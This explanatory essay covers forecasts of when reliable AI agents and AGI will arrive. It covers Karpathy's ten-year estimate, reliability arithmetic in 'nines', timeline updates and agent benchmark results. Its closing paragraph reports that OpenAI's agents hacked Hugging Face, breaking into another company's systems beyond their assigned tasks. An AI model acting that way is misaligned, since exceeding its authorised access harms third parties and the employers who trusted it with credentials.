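Suppose an agent saves $20 each time it does a task that people almost never fail, and nobody checks the result. If a failure costs $2,000, the agent needs two nines, meaning it has to fail less than 1% of the time. If a failure costs $2 million, it needs five nines. A checker who catches nine in ten failures lowers either requirement by one nine, but the checker's pay has to come out of the $20. If the person doing the task already fails once in 100 attempts, an agent with two nines is good enough even when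 a failure costs $2 million, because it fails no more often than the person it replaces.

People judge machines more harshly than human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the public wants them to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers, as Nusca reported. One failure can also harm a company far more than it harms the victim. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and the business never recovered. A robotaxi company must therefore at least match human drivers' reliability, and may need one or two more nines.

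Being able to catch a failure in time matters at least as much. A Waymo car has just over two nines of reliability per mile if every request for help counts as a failure, but about eight if only serious injuries count. This is possible partly because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and request help. The construction closures were dangerous because the cars drove in without detecting that they needed help.

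An agent that stops when it should could likewise be useful with far fewer nines than one that keeps going. But stopping has to be safe, and someone has to be able to repair what the agent has already done. A programmer can reverse a bad change in seconds if a test catches it before release, but a leak of Social Security numbers can't be undone, so an agent with access to them may need as many nines as a car.

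## The ten-year forecast and its critics

Karpathy first gave the ten-year figure for agents. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "we'll be working with these things for a decade" and that they would keep getting better. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, titled the episode *AGI is still a decade away*, which is a much larger claim because AGI, by Karpathy's definition, has to do every job, while an agent hired like an intern has to do only one.

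Karpathy then applied the ten-year figure to AGI himself, in a follow-up post on X on 18 October 2025, the day after the episode came out. He wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* He called his timelines "5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at San Francisco's AI house parties, but still optimistic compared with those of "AI deniers and skeptics". Zvi inferred from the multiple that the party guests expected AGI in one or two years. The people Zvi reads mostly expected it in four to ten, which put Karpathy at the slow end of that group.

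The heads of AI companies were more optimistic. Roytburg lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Altman's forecast had earlier been closer to Karpathy's. In September 2024, as the podcast host John Coogan pointed out, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and three thousand days is a little over eight years.

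### Ten years as reassurance or alarm

Many sceptics took the interview as a victory. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler (2025) describes people concluding that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, had been right, and that everyone who expected AGI within a few years had "lost the war". Coogan thought Yann LeCun and Tyler Cowen, who both expected slow progress, also looked good. Zvi answered that forecasters earn credit when events bear them out, not when someone else makes a similar forecast.

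Karpathy also offers little support to anyone who thinks AGI is many decades off. He told Patel he was reacting to very fast timelines, and his post criticised the deniers too. In the newsletter Understanding AI, a writer just back from a conference full of "AGI-pilled" people welcomed his frustration with both extremes.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, accepted the ten-year estimate but objected to treating it as reassuring. Miles found it strange that the "anti hype" position was now that AGI is a decade away, which he called very alarming and possibly too little time to prepare. Wildeford wanted people to accept both that current AI is "slop" marketed dishonestly and that a staggering transformation, possibly including human extinction, is 5 to 20 years away and calls for major policy action now.

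Karpathy expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich economies already have, because earlier technologies, including computers, had spread gradually and never produced a visible jump. Zvi could not reconcile this with Karpathy's expectation of an exponential that would become "extremely vertical". A ten-year wait may give governments more time, but it is little evidence of how disruptive AGI will be once it exists. The critics have the better argument on that question, because machines that can do any job would remove the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth.

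### Would the next ten years be like the last?

Zvi thought a decade was "an eternity" for useful agents, though a less strange forecast for full AGI. He believed that agents outside coding mostly lacked context and had trouble with particular details of using a computer, and that developers could fix much of that quickly. He guessed that the agent Karpathy had in mind might essentially have to be AGI.

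Karpathy and Zvi disagreed more deeply about how fast AI would improve. Karpathy expected algorithms, data and hardware to improve at about the rate they had in the past, and he thought all of them had to improve together. Zvi replied that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. He also thought it "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, because investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research.

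Thirteen months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on the last point, based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

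If Karpathy's decade means ten years of progress at the old pace, about nine remained in November 2026. At double that pace, the remaining progress would take four and a half years, until 2031. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would take until 2033. Any further acceleration would bring the date closer. But METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Karpathy's list of missing abilities includes remembering what a colleague said last week. Nobody has shown that the pace of progress on those abilities has doubled too.

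### The *AI 2027* forecasters

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, speeds up research there, and reaches superintelligence within the year. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to its timeline forecast, but its estimate of the time until superhuman coders was about three times as long as the other contributors' estimates, partly because AI companies might prefer selling products to automating their own research. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, Dan Schwarz wrote that Karpathy offered AI experts a better argument against short timelines than FutureSearch had. Karpathy had explained what was holding back coding agents, the starting point of the scenario.

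Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had become less bullish by then. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2029, and Lifland's was about 2032, midway between Kokotajlo's date and Karpathy's. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Their forecasts then moved the other way. The table gives their median dates for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026).

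| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Faster progress in coding explains much of the change, but Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for such an AI. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that to one year. The forecasts are also very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

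In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they all now expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, reliable agents will arrive about two years after Karpathy forecast that they were a decade away.

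The group calls METR's assessment its single biggest source, which is a lot of weight to put on one heavily redacted report about one company. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to be wary of the model that produced the old one.

Other well-informed people still expect a longer wait than Karpathy did. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Karpathy's 2035 now falls between Erdil's date and Kokotajlo's. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep producing better AI with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil puts the chance of that happening in the next three years at 10–20%,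 and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

### Karpathy changes his mind about coding agents

In November 2025 Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions reversed. In a January post, covered in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming and wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

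He put it more bluntly in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February: "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His example was a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the request in English, and an agent working alone took 30 minutes to finish a program that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. In March he said on the No Priors podcast that he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). He also had an agent running his home's lights, heating, pool and security system through WhatsApp messages.

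The January post also listed many complaints. Karpathy said anyone with code that matters should watch the agents "like a hawk". He said they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask for clarification, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. So by his own account, the January agents still lacked two of the habits he had asked for in October. In February he said they still needed human "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight", according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

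The Decoder and the podcast host Wiblin (2026) both described this as a complete reversal. Karpathy had certainly reversed his view of coding agents, which he had found no help on nanochat. But in the published accounts of these statements, he neither repeats nor withdraws the ten-year forecast. An agent that needs close supervision is not yet the employee he had in mind.

Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) confirms that he announced the move on 19 May 2026 and would work on pre-training, the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge and abilities. His new group is to use Claude to speed up that research, according to Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic to Lead Claude-Assisted Pre-Training Research* (2026). The previous October, he had cited the models' weakness at AI research as one reason for longer timelines. Taking the job suggests that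 he now thinks they can help with it, though it doesn't show when he expects them to do it unsupervised.

### A sudden threshold on a steady march

An agent's usefulness can jump while its reliability rises smoothly, so Karpathy's December experience may be consistent with a steady march of nines. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand, or 20 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 60 minutes cleaning up and 60 doing the task by hand. The agent then saves time on average only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

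| Agent's success rate | Nines | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 68 minutes |
| 90% | 1 | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 2 | 21 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 | 20 minutes |

At a 60% success rate the agent wastes the programmer's time, and at 90% it saves nearly half of it. The break-even point is 67%, and a sensible programmer would hand over nearly every task of this kind soon after the agent passed it. An improvement of about half a nine around that point could therefore raise the share of agent-written code from 20% to 80% in a few weeks, even if agents didn't become four times better.

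The second and third nines save very little time, because by then nearly all the time goes into instructing the agent and checking its work. Karpathy seems to have reached this stage. In a 2026 interview that Dubach quotes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy says "I'm becoming a bottleneck", because he still has to know what he is building, why it is worth building, and how to direct his agents.

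To save the remaining time, the programmer has to stop checking the agent's work, so the agent must be far more reliable. Suppose the 20 minutes are all checking, and a check catches every error. If a missed error wastes 40 hours of work, skipping the check saves time on average only once the agent has slightly more than two nines. If it wastes 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, the agent needs nearly four. So an agent can change how a programmer works at one nine and still be several nines short of working alone.

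This shows that the threshold is compatible with the march of nines, but it isn't evidence for the march. Karpathy credited the new models' higher quality, coherence and tenacity, which sounds more like the models gaining a missing ability than engineers fixing one fault after another. That counts against the part of his October case in which he expected the missing abilities to take years of work. At least in programming, one important gap largely closed within two months of the interview.

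### What agents could do by late 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, was also surprised by how quickly agents improved. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best agent would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) raised the estimate to more than 100 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

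Opus 4.6's results are less impressive when judged on reliability. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, but it solved only four of them reliably. Cotra suggests a way around this for very large projects, which human teams already divide into smaller pieces. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might split up a project of any size and hand out the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

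*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader test, and one closer to Karpathy's question about when a manager would give the work to an agent. The test uses 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, most of them bought from the professionals who had done them. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

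The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for the November model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise comes from better testing. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 each agent had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is much faster than a ten-year forecast would suggest.

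A score of 41.3% is less than a quarter of one nine. Nines are a poor measure of progress at this stage, because they hardly move until an agent can do most of the work. But the score does show that the best agent is still far from replacing a freelancer whose work clients readily accept. Anthropic's table has similar gaps on other tests. The best score on a test of business workflows is 53.9%. On a partial test of computer use, one of the weaknesses Karpathy named in October 2025, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3%, which is almost one nine.

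Checking agents' freelance work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, but it overestimated the success rates of two new models by factors of 2.3 and 2.9. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice. Until AI judges can do that reliably, human reviewers will have to check agents' work, and the time they have will limit how much of that work a company can use.

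The index also leaves out much of what an employee does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to people and work whose results take time to appear. In a review recorded on 3 July 2026, Wiblin counted the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world ones among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by letting AI managers run a real café and shop, where the AIs have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin found this year's evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looks.

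After Wiblin made that recording, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A task-completion score would not reflect a failure like this, because an agent can finish its assignment and still break into someone else's systems. An employer who gives an agent passwords and a company credit card therefore needs to know how often it does something unauthorised, as well as how often it completes its tasks.
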